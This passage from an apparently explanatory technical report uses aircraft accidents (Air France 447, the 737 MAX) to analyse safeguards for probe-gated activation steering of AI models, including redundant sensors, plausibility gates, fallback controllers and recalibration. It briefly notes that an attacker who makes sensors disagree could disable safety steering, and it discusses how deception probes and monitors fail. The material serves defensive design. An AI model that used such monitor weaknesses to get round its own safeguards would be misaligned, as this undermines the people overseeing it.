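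A single sensor should not be able to trigger repeated interventions on its own. A biased probe in a steering controller creates the same risk, because its error recurs at each check and can trigger an edit at every token.

### Air France 447: losing the signal

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the plane's airspeed probes. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall (when the wings lose lift).

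The captain was resting, and the two copilots had no in-flight training in manual control or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Within a minute, their inputs took the aircraft outside its safe operating range. Each cockpit display had shown a wrong speed for about a minute at most, but the aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

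No cockpit message clearly identified the disagreement between the speeds. The stall warning depended on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning then stopped, even if the aircraft was still stalled.

A developer therefore has to decide in advance what a controller does when it loses its signal. Suppose software records a failed reading as 0. Then, whatever the model is doing, a gate that fires on high scores never fires, and activation capping with a threshold of 10, which responds to low scores, adds 10 units at every token.

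### Six safeguards

The table lists six safeguards. "Proposed" means that the idea carries over from engineering but none of the language-model studies described earlier tested it. Other developers may have tested it.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant sensors | More computation, and more false alarms or shutdowns | Tested on language models for flagging requests; proposed for steering |
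| Plausibility checks | Some useful interventions lost | Tested on image and robot models; simple distance checks did poorly on language models |
| Limits on actions | Some corrections too weak | Used on language models, but not tested separately |
| Fallback controller | A second system to build and test | Withholding answers tested on language models; Simplex architecture proposed |
| Observation-only running | A period without protection | Proposed, though offline tests on real prompts come close |
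| Recalibration on steered activations | New labelled data after each change | Used to build steering vectors for language models; proposed for probes |

### Redundant sensors

The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the aircraft. A 21-degree error in one sensor would exceed it, but the comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, and it would miss the same error in both. With three sensors, a system can reject one that disagrees with the other two, but Air France 447 had three sources of airspeed and ice affected them all.

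The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose a controller acts if either of two probes fires, each probe misses a share p of bad cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each probe misses 10% of bad cases, the two together miss 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same cases. The second probe also adds its own false alarms.

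Probes trained on the same data are not independent. Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes all did well on familiar data and much worse on the same new data. Sensors of different kinds are more likely to make different mistakes. The Gemini cascade combines two kinds by having a language model read the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. Different training data may also help. But a request whose purpose is disguised can mislead both a probe and a model that reads the text.

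Switching steering off whenever two sensors disagree works better when the steering is an optional improvement than when it is a safety measure. If the steering prevents harmful answers, an attacker who can make the sensors disagree can turn it off.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check tests whether a reading makes sense before the controller uses it. The new MCAS software takes the median of the left sensor's reading, the right sensor's reading and its own previous output. This reduces the effect of a sensor whose readings swing back and forth, but it cannot correct a bias that both sensors share.

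The FAA distinguishes failures that the electronics detect from readings that look valid but are wrong. If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other. A bent or miscalibrated sensor still sends a normal signal, so the fault can be found only by comparing its reading with the other sensor's. Most probe failures resemble the bent sensor, because a linear probe outputs a number for any activation, including one unlike anything in its training data.

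In Liu and Chen's pronoun tests, nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far an activation is from natural ones, did worse than guessing at detecting edits that worked through hidden pathways. SteerAct, a method for steering robots, had more success with a support gate that checks whether a feature's history resembles the stored attempts. Without the gate, steering brought no improvement.

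### Steering only when the reconstruction is good

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used an SAE's reconstruction error as a plausibility check for steering. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its activation with activations for written class names. Their method makes the image's active SAE features stronger by a factor γ, takes the resulting change in the reconstruction, and adds it to the activation at strength λ. It then restores the activation's original length. Before that last step, the edited activation is:

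h′ = h + α(h − b₀) + α(ĥ − h), where α = λ(γ − 1)

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, and b₀ is the decoder's offset, which is close to the average activation μ. The first added term exaggerates how the image differs from the average. The second adds the SAE's reconstruction error. To compare their sizes, Chatzoudis and colleagues calculate the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for each image:

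FVU = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

The error term is about √FVU times as long as the intended term. The researchers trained a single SAE on three image sets: CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), Tiny-ImageNet (a wider range of objects) and CUB-200 (birds). FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, so the error term was roughly 0.46 times as long as the intended term. On CUB-200, FVU was about 1.93, so the error term was about 1.4 times as long. The training data probably included too few bird photographs for the SAE to learn them well.

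The gate skips steering if an image's FVU is above a threshold, and CLIP then classifies the original activation. To set the threshold without labels, the researchers used training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In the strictest version, 90% of these images fell below the threshold. They applied the same threshold to all three training collections and to six collections that the SAE had not seen:

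| Images | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, always steering | Accuracy, gated | Share steered by the gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.63% | 64.27% | 99.93% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64% | 59.73% | 59.29% | 85.0% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76% | 48.81% | 51.76% | 0.0% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.00% |
| Food101 | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.72% | 0.00% |
| Flower102 | 63.70% | 64.11% | 63.70% | 0.11% |
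| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53% | 79.72% | 78.44% | 2.30% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.80% | 0.11% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 30.39% | 54.20% |

The gate prevented losses of about 3 points on birds and 6 points on aircraft and scenes, while keeping most of the gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It also eliminated small gains on food, flowers and Caltech101. The whole method, including this check, adds less than 0.1% to CLIP's computation.

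On most collections, the gate steered either nearly all images or almost none, so the results show that it can recognise unsuitable collections but give less evidence about whether it can pick out individual images. EuroSAT is the best test of the latter, because the gate steered about half of its images. Gated accuracy was 1.22 points lower than without steering, so accuracy on the steered half must have fallen by about 2.3 points. Steering the other half would have raised accuracy there by about 0.8 points, so the gate tended to steer the wrong images. Skipping images at random at the same rate should have given about 31.1% accuracy.

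Small differences in the table are unreliable. On CIFAR-100, the gated and ungated results differ by 0.36 points, but the gate left only 0.07% of images unsteered, which could change accuracy by at most 0.07 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues may have used slightly different settings for the two results. With a looser threshold, which 99.5% of the calibration images passed, the gate steered 92% of the EuroSAT images, and accuracy was 31.65%, about the same as without steering.

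Steering may not help even when a low FVU shows that the SAE can rebuild an activation accurately. With perfect reconstruction, the error term is zero and the edit exaggerates everything distinctive about the image, including a background unrelated to its class. In a separate test, the researchers used the true labels of similar images to choose which features to amplify. On one version of CLIP, this raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 21.4 points, while amplifying all active features raised it by 4.1. Steering with the same labels but no SAE raised accuracy by 20.2 points, so most of the gain came from the labels.

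A high FVU can also be a false alarm. If the SAE returns only the average activation, FVU is about 1, but steering changes nothing because the two added terms cancel.

The check would also miss feature absorption, and it cannot detect a shift caused by the edit, because the software calculates FVU before making the edit. These limits would also apply to a language model, where each edit can affect later tokens. The study tested only image classification, where the model makes one decision per image and an edit has no later steps to affect.

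### Limits on the size and number of actions

The redesigned MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the stabiliser more than 2.5 degrees in total during that event. To limit the effect of repeated events, the software also compares the stabiliser's position with its position at the first activation, and disables MCAS before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the control column alone.

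During development, Boeing had raised the limit on one command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its simulator tests for the hazard assessment never let a false activation reach the full 2.5 degrees. A developer should therefore test a steering controller with the strength held at its maximum. The robot arm in the earlier tests usually failed at that setting.

A language-model controller could limit the size of each edit, the number of edited tokens, or the total change in the output. With a limit of 5 units per edit, a faulty sensor could cause an edit of at most 5 units, but a token that needed 8 units would also get only 5. To limit the total change, software could run the model with and without steering and compare the next-token probabilities, but this roughly doubles the computation.

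Zavattari and colleagues' controller makes only one edit per request, and its good results show that steering can be useful even under a strict limit. They did not compare it with a version that could make more edits, so the limit's effect on those results is unknown.

### A simpler fallback controller

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simpler, well-tested one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system to safety. For example, a car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the braking controller while at least 42 metres remain.

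A language model has no known equivalent of a stopping distance, but software could hold back each passage until a check is complete, which would delay the output.

The right fallback also depends on the purpose of the steering. In the CLIP study, the unsteered model is a reasonable fallback because it still classifies images fairly well. In Lu and colleagues' tests with harmful characters, most unsteered answers were harmful, so switching off activation capping would be a poor fallback. The system could instead refuse to answer or send the request to a person. Liu tested a similar approach by withholding doubtful medical answers, which improved accuracy on the rest but left two in five questions unanswered.

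A fallback needs its own tests, particularly if it relies on people. The crew of Air France 447 had to take over in conditions they had not trained for. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required that safe flight following any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

### Running in observation only

Before letting the controller change the model, a developer can run the sensor and controller on real traffic and only record the actions they would take. This would show how often a gate fires while it can't do any harm. Counting the firings could have shown, without any labels, that Liu's gate was almost always open. To notice that Xun's gate never opened when it was needed, a developer would also have to know which cases needed help.

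This is slow when the bad behaviour is rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is bad, a developer needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case, and far more to estimate the detection rate. The new controller does not protect users during this period.

Someone also has to look at the records. The Indonesian aircraft's flight recorder stored the 21-degree difference between the sensors on the flight before the crash, but the cockpit alert for such disagreements worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which this one lacked.

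Observing an unsteered model cannot show what steering does. A careful next step would be to steer a small random share of low-risk requests and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

### Recalibration on steered activations

Once steering begins, a developer can collect the new activations, label the answers with an outcome measure, and adjust the probe. Suppose harmless answers score at most 10 without steering, harmful ones score at least 14, and steering adds 3 to every score. Raising the threshold from 10 to 13 separates the two groups again. But if steering adds 5 to harmless scores and nothing to harmful ones, no threshold fully separates them, so the developer has to retrain the probe or find another sensor.

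This may take several rounds, as with DAgger. PID Steering already makes partial use of steered activations, but it uses them to build steering vectors rather than to recalibrate a probe.

Recalibration can also introduce errors. The 21-degree bias on the Indonesian aircraft came from a faulty calibration during a repair. The revised repair manual requires a final independent check for bias. The equivalent for a probe is to test the new threshold on steered answers that were not used to set it.
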